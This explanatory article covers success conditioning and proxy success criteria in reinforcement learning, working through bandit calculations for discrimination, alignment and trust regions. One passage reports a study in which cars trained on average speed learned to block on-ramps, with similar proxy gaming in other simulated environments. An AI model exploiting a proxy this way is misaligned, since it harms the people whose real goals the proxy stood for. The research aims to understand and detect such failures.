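# Proxy success criteria and faithful objectives: when sharper discrimination outweighs imperfect alignment

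## Improving a policy by copying its successes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from scores on its own attempts, without being shown the correct action. One of the simplest methods takes a batch of attempts, keeps the successful ones, and trains the system to act as it did in those. This requires a definition of success. The natural choice is the quantity people want to raise, but in practice they often use a cruder proxy, such as whether the score was above 0.84. The question is whether training on such a proxy can work better than training on the quantity itself.

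A proxy's sharper discrimination can outweigh its imperfect alignment, though not reliably. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) works out exactly when it does. His analysis needs only a few definitions and one application of Bayes' rule.

### Policies, action values and advantages

The simplest setting is a bandit, named after the slot machine. A player pulls one of several arms, the arm gives a random reward, and the game ends. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A bandit has only one situation, so its policy is a list of probabilities, one per arm, that add up to 1. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data and the one we want to improve. Its probability of choosing arm a is π(a).

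Suppose for now that every pull ends in either success or failure. The action value Q(a) is the probability of success after pulling arm a. The average value V is the behaviour policy's success rate, the sum of π(a) × Q(a) over all arms. The advantage of an arm is Q(a) − V, the amount by which it beats the average. If the behaviour policy pulls two arms equally often, and the arms succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, then V is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. Advantages always average to zero under the behaviour policy. A new policy does better exactly when the advantages of the arms it pulls average more than zero. This happens when it moves probability, on balance, from arms with lower action values to arms with higher ones.

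In longer tasks, a trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions that is judged a success or failure at the end. The action value, Q, is then the probability of eventual success if the system takes a given action in the current situation and follows the behaviour policy from then on. Russo points out that text generation fits this description. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the behaviour policy is the model's distribution over next tokens. For a token halfway through a solution to a mathematics problem, Q is the share of the model's continuations from that token that end in a correct answer.

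### What conditioning on success does to the probabilities

Success conditioning replaces the behaviour policy by the distribution of actions it took in the cases that succeeded. For a bandit, the new probability of arm a is the probability that the player pulled a, given that the pull succeeded. Bayes' rule turns this into quantities already defined:

P(a | success) = P(a and success) / P(success) = π(a) × Q(a) / V

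The new probability of an action is its old probability times Q/V. In a longer task, the same formula holds separately in every situation. Since Q = V + advantage, the multiplier Q/V equals 1 + advantage/V. An action 10% better than average therefore becomes 10% more likely, and an action that never succeeds drops to probability zero. An action that the behaviour policy never takes stays at probability zero, however good it is, because there are no successes to copy.

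When the arms have success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the multipliers are 0.4 and 1.6, and the new policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Its success rate is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. One round closes 60% of the gap between the old rate of 0.5 and the best available rate of 0.8.

Russo also uses two arms with close success rates, 0.495 and 0.505, and a behaviour policy that again pulls each arm half the time. V is still 0.5, but the multipliers are only 0.99 and 1.01, so the new policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling the second arm would give 0.505, so the gain of 0.00005 closes 1% of the gap to the best arm.

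More data would not improve this result, because the calculation already assumes that the success rates are known perfectly, and anyone who knew them would pull the second arm. Success conditioning fails here because knowing that a pull succeeded gives almost no information about which arm was pulled. Russo measures this information with a quantity he calls action-influence, which depends on how widely the action values vary relative to their average. When action-influence is small, success conditioning hardly changes the policy. Russo regards this as a fairly benign failure, since the policy does not get worse and anyone comparing the old and new policies can see that little has changed.

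The update predates its current name. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive the same formula for reward-weighted regression, a method they trace to Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Peters and Schaal (2007). The method fits the new policy to all the actions in the data, weighting each by the return that followed. When returns are only 0 or 1, this is equivalent to filtering out the failures, because they get zero weight.

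### Where developers use it

This method is appealing partly because it does not require calculating Q or V. A developer collects the successful trajectories and trains a model to predict the next action in them, as with human demonstrations. The policy that best predicts those actions is the success-conditioned policy, so ordinary supervised learning approximates the formula.

In language-model training, copying a policy's successes is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the standard recipe for mathematics, which is to sample several attempts at each problem, keep only those with correct final answers, and fine-tune on them. Problems with mixed outcomes are the most useful, because there is nothing to copy when every attempt fails and nothing to filter out when every attempt succeeds. STaR, an earlier method that *Tapered Off-Policy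 REINFORCE* (2025) groups with the related methods ReST and ReST-EM, applies the idea to reasoning. The model writes its own rationales, and the developers train it on the ones that led to correct answers.

The practice is still in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that works with images and physical tasks, trained with a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers sample four chains of reasoning per query from the model produced by the first stage, filter them to about one million examples, and use these to retrain from the clean pre-trained checkpoint. One filter is a second language model that scores each chain for coherence, repetition and whether its steps are based on the image. Success in this pipeline therefore requires more than a right answer, and the developers devised part of its definition themselves.

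*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) lists robot controllers trained on other robots' successful runs, and others that fine-tune themselves on their own successful practice runs.

A separate line of work conditions on a numerical return instead of a yes-or-no measure of success. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) train a sequence model on past trajectories and the returns they earned. The user then enters a desired return, and the model generates the actions that went with returns of that size in the data. They report that it matched or exceeded the best methods then available for learning from a fixed dataset without a model of the environment, on Atari games and two other sets of tasks. The user still chooses a success criterion by entering the desired return, but does so when using the model instead of before training.

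### A faithful label for graded outcomes

So far, we have assumed that every outcome is either a success or a failure. Many outcomes are instead a matter of degree. A summary can be 70% right, or a delivery route somewhat slow, and the goal is to raise the average of some score. Call this score the true return, Y, and suppose it lies between 0 and 1. Conditioning on success still requires a yes-or-no label for every trajectory, so Y must be converted into one.

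Russo assigns each trajectory a faithful label by flipping a weighted coin once. A trajectory with return Y counts as a success with probability Y and as a failure otherwise, and the label then stays fixed. For example, a summary with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of joining the examples to copy. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) had already used the same flip to extend an algorithm for yes-or-no payoffs to payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1.

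The faithful label passes a bad summary with a return of 0.2 one time in five, but such errors cancel on average. For any policy, the probability that a trajectory earns a success label is the average of Y over the trajectories the policy produces. The success rate therefore equals the average true return, and raising one raises the other by the same amount. The equality also holds for each arm. If an arm's average return is 0.6, its pulls earn success labels 60% of the time, so its Q under the faithful label is its average return. A developer doesn't need to flip actual coins, because training on every trajectory with weight Y leads to the same policy in the limit of plentiful data. The coin matters for the theory because it turns graded returns into the yes-or-no setting in which Bayes' rule gave the formula.

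Conditioning on the faithful label cannot lower the average true return. For a bandit the proof takes two lines. The new policy gives arm a the probability π(a)Q(a)/V, so its average return is the sum of π(a)Q(a)²/V, which is the average of Q² divided by the average of Q. Subtract the old average, V, and the gain comes out as

gain = variance of Q / V

where the variance is over arms drawn from the behaviour policy. A variance is never negative, so neither is the gain, and it is zero only when all the arms the policy uses are equally good. In the example with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the variance is 0.005² = 0.000025, and dividing by 0.5 gives the 0.00005 found above.

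Both Russo and Štrupl et al. reach the same conclusion for longer tasks by a stepwise argument. If the system uses the new policy for one action and the behaviour policy afterwards, then by the calculation for bandits, the expected result in every situation is at least as good as using the behaviour policy throughout. Using the new policy for two actions is in turn at least as good as using it for one, and so on until it governs the whole task. Brun and Sun extend the result to tasks that pay rewards along the way, replacing the probability of success with expected future reward. They add that the new policy can then no longer be read as "what the system did when it succeeded", although the formula and the guarantee still hold.

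The guarantee applies to the exact success-conditioned policy. A model that imperfectly fits a limited set of successes can do worse than that policy, and could in principle do worse than the behaviour policy, particularly where the guaranteed gain is as small as 0.00005.

### Proxy success criteria

A proxy success criterion is any other rule, chosen by hand, for what counts as success. The most direct example is return thresholding, which counts a trajectory as a success if its true return exceeds a chosen number. With a threshold of 0.84, a return of 0.85 is a success and a return of 0.83 is a failure.

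A closely related method keeps a fixed share of the trajectories, the top k per cent, and lets the data determine the threshold. If the policy improves and the developer collects a new batch, the threshold rises. The target return in a Decision Transformer works similarly, but the criterion is a return equal to a specified value rather than above it.

All-or-nothing grading is common for tasks that come with a checklist. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes two ways to score a response. One accepts it only if it satisfies every constraint in the instruction, and the other records the share of constraints it satisfies. A response that meets nine constraints out of ten scores 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second. If the share is the true return, all-or-nothing grading is return thresholding with the threshold just below 1. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) instead trains on the fraction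 of criteria met, with 10 to 40 criteria per task, because partial credit lets the model learn from responses that are nearly right.

Strictness alone does not make a label a proxy, however. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models follow complicated instructions, reports the percentage of responses that satisfy every criterion. If the goal is to raise that percentage, the all-or-nothing label is faithful and the fraction of criteria satisfied is the proxy. Whether a label is faithful depends entirely on which average one wants to raise, and people who compare training rewards do not always decide that beforehand.

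The no-harm guarantee does not cover proxies. The proof still applies to them, but what it protects is the success rate under the proxy, which may or may not bring the true return along. A small calculation shows both possibilities. Let one arm always pay 0.6, and let a second arm pay 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, so that its average is 0.3. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time and earns 0.45 on average. Applying the formula with three different labels gives these policies:

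| Success label | Probability of the steady arm | Probability of the erratic arm | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Faithful coin flip | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Return above 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Return above 0.84 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The threshold of 0.5 improves the policy more than the faithful label does. Under the faithful label, the steady arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and the erratic arm with probability 0.3. Under the threshold, the steady arm always succeeds and the erratic arm's rate stays at 0.3, so the policy shifts further toward the steady arm, which is the better of the two. Russo finds the same pattern in a larger bandit with one good arm and ninety-nine erratic ones.

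When the success threshold is 0.84, the steady arm never reaches it. All the successes come from the erratic arm, so the new policy, which copies the successes, pulls only that arm. Its success rate under the proxy doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, while the average true return drops by a third.

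## Discrimination: how strongly success depends on the action

Success conditioning changes a policy only as far as success depends on the action, and discrimination measures that dependence. It is the standard deviation of the action values divided by their mean, V, over actions drawn from the behaviour policy. Russo works with its square, the action-influence I:

I = (standard deviation of Q / V)² = variance of Q / V²

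For two equally likely arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, each rate lies 0.3 from the mean of 0.5. Discrimination is therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and influence is 0.36. For success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, discrimination is 0.01 and influence is 0.0001.

### Improvement, distance and influence are equal

In the proof of the no-harm guarantee, the gain from one round was the variance of Q divided by V. Dividing that gain by V gives the relative gain, the variance of Q divided by V², which is the influence I. An influence of 0.36 therefore means that one round raises the success rate by 36%, here from 0.5 to 0.68.

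Influence also equals the distance that the policy moves, if chi-squared divergence is the measure of distance. To calculate it, take the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, subtract 1, square the result, and average over actions drawn from the old policy:

χ² = sum of π(a) × (new π(a) / π(a) − 1)²

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Under success conditioning, the ratio is 1 + advantage/V, so its difference from 1, which gets squared, is advantage/V. Advantages average zero, so the average of their squares is the variance of Q, and dividing by V² gives I again. In the example, the multipliers 0.4 and 1.6 both differ from 1 by 0.6, so the divergence is 0.6² = 0.36.

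Russo proves that the three quantities are equal in every situation of a longer task, where relative improvement means the gain from using the new policy for one action and the behaviour policy afterwards. Using the new policy throughout raises the chance of success from that situation by at least the fraction I. The distance between the two policies therefore indicates the size of the improvement before anyone tries the new policy.

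Biologists know the first half of this identity as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from the 1930s. *Information and (co-)variances in discrete evolutionary genetics involving solely selection* (2009) sets it out for a population that carries several variants of one gene. If π(a) is a variant's share of the population and Q(a) is its fitness, average fitness grows each generation by a fraction equal to I. Crow later named this ratio the "opportunity for selection". According to *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides*, it sets an upper limit on how much selection can change average fitness. Real populations can fall short of that limit because offspring only partly resemble their parents, whereas exact success conditioning always reaches it because it copies perfectly.

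### The trust-region problem

A trust-region method searches for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one. The distance is limited because action values describe what happens if the current policy takes over after one action, so they become a worse guide as the new policy departs from it. Success conditioning solves a problem of this kind, although it only filters and copies, with no explicit limit. For a single situation, it finds the policy with the highest average action value among all those within a chi-squared distance of I from the behaviour policy.

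The proof starts by writing a new policy's average advantage as the average, under the behaviour policy, of (ratio − 1) × advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of Q. Inside the region, the first factor is at most √I, and the second is V√I by definition, so no allowed policy can gain more than V × I, which is exactly what success conditioning gains. In longer tasks, Russo limits the sum of the distances over all situations, weighted by how often successful trajectories visit each one.

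In Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, the developer sets the size of the trust region, whereas in success conditioning it is determined by the data. The two methods also measure the distance between policies differently. TRPO uses a form of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that heavily penalises dropping an action the old policy took. Success conditioning uses chi-squared divergence, which penalises this only lightly but also penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, as in one of Russo's illustrations. Moving all the probability to the first action gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/0.49 − 1, or about 1.04. Moving it all to the third gives 1/0.02 − 1 = 49.

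Another form of KL divergence, with the old and new policies swapped, also discourages making rare actions more likely, but much less strongly. If the behaviour policy takes an action once in a million times, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows the new policy to take it with a probability of at most about 0.001, while the same limit on this KL divergence allows about 0.095. A method that stays this close to past behaviour will be slow to exploit a rare but excellent action. Brun and Sun suggest that this slowness "can be viewed as a feature", because it avoids drastic changes in the system's behaviour.

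The choice of divergence matters less when the steps are small. *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that a family of smooth divergences, including KL, behaves like chi-squared as the steps shrink toward zero. With an influence of 0.0001, success conditioning is practically the same as a very cautious version of many other methods.

### Why the spread is relative to the mean

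The same gap between two success rates can produce very different influences. The following calculations all assume two equally likely arms whose success rates differ by 0.01:

| Success rates | Average, V | Discrimination | Influence, I | New probabilities | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0125 |
| 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.50005 |
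| 0.985 and 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 0.497 and 0.503 | 0.99003 |

The standard deviation is 0.005 in every row, and only the mean differs. In the first row, where success is rare, the better arm succeeds three times as often as the worse one, so three in four successes come from it, and copying successes closes half the gap to the better arm. In the second row, where both rates are near one half, 50.5% of successes come from the better arm, and copying them closes 1% of the gap.

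In the last row, the failures are the informative outcomes, because the worse arm fails three times as often as the better one. Success conditioning discards those failures, so a policy that already succeeds 99% of the time has little to gain from imitating its own successes, even when its failures clearly show which action is worse.

Making success rarer sharpens selection only if the gap between the actions' success rates does not shrink in proportion. Halving both rates halves both the standard deviation and the mean, so influence stays the same. A stricter criterion raises discrimination when it lowers both rates by about the same amount. For example, subtracting 0.49 from both rates in the second row gives the rates in the first.

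### Moving the zero point

This subtraction can sometimes be made without losing faithfulness, because more than one label is faithful. So far, a trajectory with return Y has counted as a success with probability Y, but any positive multiple of Y that stays between 0 and 1 would also be faithful. Using Y/2, for example, halves both V and every action value Q, so the multipliers Q/V and the new policy stay the same. The only difference is that there are half as many successes to learn from.

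Adding a positive constant to the success probability, by contrast, lowers discrimination. Suppose two equally likely arms have average returns of 0.2 and 0.8, and a developer labels each trajectory a success with probability 0.5 + 0.5Y. The arms then succeed at rates of 0.6 and 0.9. The success rate still rises linearly with the average return, so any policy that raises one raises the other, but discrimination falls from 0.6 to 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. The new policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and earns an average return of 0.56, compared with 0.68 under the original label.

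Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Consider ratings from one to five stars, and a policy that gives two kinds of answer equally often, with average ratings of three and four stars. Dividing the ratings by five produces returns between 0.2 and 1, and action values of 0.6 and 0.8. One round of success conditioning then raises the average rating from 3.5 to 3.57. But every answer gets at least one star, so the first star doesn't help distinguish better answers from worse ones. Subtracting that star and dividing by four gives action values of 0.5 and 0.75, and the average rating rises to 3.6, a 40% larger gain. In general, subtracting a guaranteed minimum return m changes the gain from the variance of Q divided by V to the variance of Q divided by V − m.

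Subtracting the free star doesn't change alignment, the correlation between the faithful and proxy action values, because subtracting a constant leaves the relative spacing of the actions unchanged. It also speeds up repeated use. Brun and Sun show that, in tasks with a single choice, the number of rounds needed depends on the ratio of the best reward to the second-best. Subtracting the star raises this ratio from 1.33 to 1.5, so the policy needs 12 rounds instead of 16 to give the better kind of answer at least 99% of the time.

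Subtracting m can also be seen as changing the step size. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, maximise the average action value minus a chi-squared divergence penalty multiplied by a "temperature". As long as no action's probability reaches zero, the solution multiplies each probability by 1 + advantage/temperature. Success conditioning corresponds to a temperature of V, and subtracting m lowers it to V − m. The formula stops applying when the temperature is below the gap between the average value and the worst action's value. Setting m to the worst action's value lowers the temperature exactly to that gap, and the worst action's probability falls to zero.

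Designers of genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selection and variation, met the same problem. An early method, fitness-proportionate selection, gives each candidate a chance to reproduce in proportion to its fitness. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) gives the example of two candidates with fitnesses of 1 and 2, which have chances of 0.33 and 0.67. Adding 10 to both fitnesses changes the chances to 0.48 and 0.52. One remedy is to subtract the worst fitness seen over the last few generations from each candidate's fitness.

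However, a later return may fall below the worst value seen so far, which would require a negative probability of success. Setting that probability to zero treats all returns below that value alike, so the label becomes a proxy. Similarly, Štrupl and colleagues accept only linear transformations of the reward, because exponential and other non-linear ones, which earlier work often used, can change which policy is best. They note that making rewards positive with a linear transformation requires a known lower bound.

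The zero point also matters when comparing labels. *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions* (2019) points out that selection by rank does not share this sensitivity to absolute values. Keeping the top 10% of trajectories, for example, gives the same result whether or not every score includes a free star. A threshold can therefore beat a faithful label just because nobody subtracted a constant from the returns. This does not explain the earlier example in which a threshold of 0.5 beat the faithful label, because the erratic arm sometimes gave zero reward and so had no guaranteed minimum to subtract.

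### How large influence can be

If p is the behaviour policy's smallest action probability, influence cannot exceed 1/p − 1. Suppose the best action succeeds with probability q. The new policy's success rate is then at most q, and the behaviour policy's is at least p × q because it takes that action with probability at least p. One round can therefore multiply the success rate by at most 1/p, so influence, which equals the relative improvement, is at most 1/p − 1. With two equally likely arms the limit is 1, and with a hundred it is 99. Influence reaches the limit only if the behaviour policy's rarest action is the only one that ever succeeds.

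When some actions are extremely rare, as they are for a language model choosing among thousands of tokens, this ceiling is too high to be informative. There is a second ceiling because no success rate can exceed 1. One round raises the success rate from V to V × (1 + I), so influence is at most 1/V − 1. This limit is 99 for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time and about 0.01 for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

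Influence also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and each complete answer counts as one action. Every action value is then 0 or 1, and influence reaches the second ceiling, 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. Exact success conditioning would leave only correct answers, though a trained model only approximates this. If each token is an action instead, the same improvement is spread over many choices, most of which may barely affect the outcome. Russo suggests that grouping consecutive actions into chunks could increase influence.

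### Amount of data and spread of outcomes

More data makes the result of success conditioning more precise but does not increase discrimination. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 pulls from two equally likely arms with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. Of the roughly 5,000 successes, the better arm should have about 50 more than the worse one. But the standard deviation of that difference is about 71, so the worse arm will have more successes about one time in four. With success rates of 0.005 and 0.015, there are only about 100 successes, and the better arm's expected lead is again 50. The standard deviation is now 10, so the worse arm almost never leads, and the smaller set of successes identifies the better arm more reliably.

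Discrimination depends on how much the average outcome varies between actions, not on luck within each action, so outcomes can vary widely even when discrimination is low. For example, if two arms each return 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, their outcomes vary as much as possible for returns between 0 and 1, but discrimination is zero because the arms are equally good. Discrimination also differs from reward variance, a measure used in research on language-model training, which is the variance of the reward over a policy's outputs and is not divided by the mean.

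A threshold can turn random variation in an action's return into a difference in success rates between actions. The steady arm that always returns 0.6 and the erratic arm that returns 1 with probability 0.3 have a discrimination of 0.15/0.45 = 0.33 under the faithful label. A threshold of 0.5 raises this to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. With a threshold of 0.84, the success rates are 0 and 0.3, and discrimination is 0.15/0.15 = 1, the highest possible value for two equally likely arms. But this threshold favors the worse arm, which is why it lowered the average return.

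## Alignment: whether the proxy favours the better actions

Discrimination cannot show that the threshold of 0.84 favours the worse arm, because it is the same whichever arm comes out ahead. Alignment depends on exactly that. It is the correlation between the true and proxy values of actions, over actions drawn from the behaviour policy. Let Q'(a) and V' be the proxy's counterparts of Q(a) and V. Then

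alignment = sum of π(a) × (Q(a) − V) × (Q'(a) − V') / (standard deviation of Q × standard deviation of Q')

A term in the sum is positive when the action is above average under both labels or below average under both, and negative when it is above average under one and below average under the other. Alignment lies between −1 and +1. Conditioning on the proxy makes actions with above-average proxy values more likely, so in a bandit, one round raises the average true return if alignment is positive and lowers it if alignment is negative.

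With two arms, alignment can only be +1 or −1, provided each label gives the arms different values. It is +1 for the steady and erratic arms when the threshold is 0.5, and −1 when the threshold is 0.84. Values in between require at least three arms.

### Errors about rare actions

Alignment weights each action by how often the behaviour policy takes it, so a large error about a rare action lowers alignment only slightly. Suppose a policy pulls two ordinary arms 49.5% of the time each and a third arm the remaining 1%. The ordinary arms return 0.2 and 0.8 on average, and the proxy has the same averages for them. The third arm always returns 0, but the proxy counts every pull of it as a success. This is the largest possible error for a single arm, yet alignment is 0.95. If the policy pulled all three arms equally often, alignment would be 0.04.

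This weighting is appropriate for one round of success conditioning, because the method cannot move far toward a rare action. The third arm's probability rises from 1% to 2%, and the average return still improves from 0.495 to 0.67. But an optimiser that always chose the arm with the highest proxy value would pull the third arm every time and get a return of zero.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking using a correlation weighted in the same way. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Such a proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about anything the base policy rarely or never does. They accept this because an earlier, stricter definition, which required that optimising the proxy could never reduce the true reward, allowed only rescaled copies of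 the true reward.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true goal is to shorten total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well when the autonomous cars drive like people. When the cars were trained on speed alone, they learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast while everyone behind them waited. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a correlation measured on human-like driving gives almost no information about what happens when a car does. In the other four environments, which included a blood-glucose simulator and a language model, the proxy also correlated with the true reward at first, and unrestrained training on it also left the true reward lower than it started.

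Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy can move before the correlation no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall. If r is the correlation and χ² is the chi-squared distance between the new policy and the base policy, the true reward cannot fall as long as the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, is at least √((1 − r²) × χ²). In the three-arm example, one round of success conditioning raises the proxy reward by 0.60 standard deviations, which is above the required 0.19, so the guarantee holds. Moving all the probability to the third arm raises it by 1.64, but the guarantee would require 3.23, and the true return drops to zero.

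In longer tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation differs from Russo's alignment because it compares immediate rewards across all situations together, while alignment compares the values of the actions available in a single situation.

### Agreement about outcomes and agreement about actions

A proxy can agree well with the true return over individual outcomes and still rank the actions in the wrong order, so comparing the two case by case may not reveal the problem.

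Let arm A always pay 0.6, and let arm B pay 1 or 0 with equal chance. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time, and a pull counts as a success if it pays more than 0.8. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Success label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Arm B wins | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Arm B loses | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The average payoff is 0.55, the average label is 0.25, and the average of payoff times label is 0.25. The covariance is therefore 0.25 − 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1125. The standard deviations are 0.357 for the payoff and 0.433 for the label, so the correlation over single pulls is 0.1125 / (0.357 × 0.433) = +0.73.

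Alignment over arms is −1. Arm A has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy value of 0, while arm B has 0.5 for both. Conditioning on success leaves only arm B, and the average return falls from 0.55 to 0.50. A label can therefore reverse the order of the actions even when no pull gets a better label than a pull that paid more.

Splitting the covariance into two parts explains the discrepancy. Differences between wins and losses within arm B contribute +0.125, and the difference between the arms contributes −0.0125. The first part is ten times larger, so the correlation over pulls is positive. But that part comes entirely from luck within arm B, and a policy can only choose the arm.

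Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for an outcome such as survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes individual-level surrogacy, where patients with better surrogate values live longer, from trial-level surrogacy, where a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival. Researchers have published many claims about surrogates without considering trial-level surrogacy, which takes a meta-analysis of several randomised trials to test.

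*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heart rhythms associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, and among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. If the treatment is switching from arm A to arm B in the bandit above, only the third condition fails. Among pulls labelled as failures, arm A gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B gives none, a difference the label does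 not record.

Pooling different situations can also hide a reversal. For example, suppose the two possible answers to an easy question have true values of 0.8 and 0.9, those to a hard question have true values of 0.1 and 0.2, and the proxy swaps the values within each pair. If all four answers are equally common, the correlation over the whole set is +0.96, because the proxy correctly scores both answers to the easy question higher. But the policy chooses between answers to the same question, and within each question alignment is −1. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from preferences, similarly warns that, in longer tasks, a learned reward can correlate well with the true one over individual states and still put whole behaviours in the wrong order.

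### The delayed-feedback bandit study

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, found what looks like a reversal of this kind in a working product. They study contextual bandits, in which the policy sees some information about the situation before it chooses an arm. Here the arms are about five versions of a push notification from a large online marketplace, and the information is the user's current state. The company wants conversions, such as purchases or bookings, but these can take up to 30 days to arrive, so it trained the bandit on a signal available the same day.

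Their alignment check uses data from a test that assigned messages nearly at random. They calculate the average proxy reward and the average conversion rate for each arm, then compute the rank correlation between the two. A clearly negative correlation means the proxy should be dropped, while a positive one only justifies a live test. Unlike Russo's alignment, this check uses the order of the arms and not the gaps between them, counts every arm equally, and averages over all users. The equal weighting matters little here because the test assigned the arms almost equally often.

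The same-day signal correlated with conversion across users, but across arms the rank correlation was about −0.8, so the messages that did best on the signal tended to convert worst. Measuring the signal over a longer window made the correlation positive. With only five arms, this is weak evidence, since a random ordering would give −0.8 or lower about one time in fifteen (8 of 120 possible orderings). Lee and colleagues call the result directional and not a properly powered test.

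They therefore tested the check on simulated data where they knew the answer. They gave the arms true conversion rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30%, and built a proxy by adding noise and a bonus to the outcome, with the largest bonus for the worst arm. This proxy's correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across individual cases but −1 across arms. The policy that maximised the proxy chose the worst arm, and so converted half as often as random choice. In a control version that gave the largest bonus to the best arm, the correlation across arms was +1, but the correlation across cases was +0.80, almost the same as for the harmful proxy.

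Another experiment used 40,000 forest plots from a public dataset. The task is to identify which of seven types of tree cover grows on each plot. Each type is an arm, and choosing the right one gives a reward of 1. The proxy is a classifier's confidence in each type. To create misalignment, Lee and colleagues trained the classifier with extra weight on rare types, multiplying each type's weight by the inverse of its frequency raised to a power γ. They compared the resulting policy with always choosing the single best type.

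With no reweighting, the policy that maximised the proxy was 50% more accurate than the best fixed choice. It was 27% less accurate at γ = 2 and 83% less accurate at γ = 4. As γ rose from 0 to 4, the arm-level correlation fell from +1.0 through +0.64, +0.21 and −0.14 to −0.82. The correlation over individual cases was still +0.32 at γ = 2 and +0.05 at γ = 3.

At γ = 2 the arm-level correlation was also still positive, so Lee and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the arm-level check catches the failure. The choice of baseline is part of the explanation. The most common type makes up roughly half of the dataset, so a policy 27% worse than always choosing it is right about 36% of the time, still far better than the 14% from choosing at random. At γ = 4, accuracy is about 8%, worse than random. A positive correlation was therefore compatible with beating a random policy, but it did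 not show that the proxy would beat the best fixed arm. Averaging over all plots also hides errors that depend on a particular plot's features.

They correctly describe reweighting rare classes as routine, but γ = 1 already gives every type the same total weight. The losses at γ = 2 and γ = 4 come from going well beyond equal weighting.

The company later tested five messages, using a reward chosen with the help of these checks. In that data, the one-day signal would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. But the messages were so similar in effect that their order was uncertain, and the overall business result was null. Nobody has yet run the decisive experiment of randomly assigning users to bandits trained on the old and new rewards.

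### Ranking accuracy and average error

Two other common measures of a proxy's quality are ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of actions that it puts in the right order, and average error, the typical distance between the proxy value and the true value. Neither can replace alignment. Take three equally likely arms with true values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so that the behaviour policy earns 0.6, and condition once on each of four proxies:

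| Proxy values | Alignment | Pairs in the right order | Average error | Highest-rated arm | Return after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.4, 0.45 | +1 | 3 of 3 | 0.30 | Best | 0.81 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | +0.97 | 2 of 3 | 0.07 | Second-best | 0.81 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | −0.29 | 2 of 3 | 0.47 | Best | 0.54 |
| 0.95, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.68 | 1 of 3 | 0.28 | Worst | 0.58 |

The proxy in the first row halves every true value. This gives it a large average error but does not change the new policy, as with the label Y/2. The last proxy has a slightly smaller average error but makes the policy worse, because nearly all of its error is on one bad arm.

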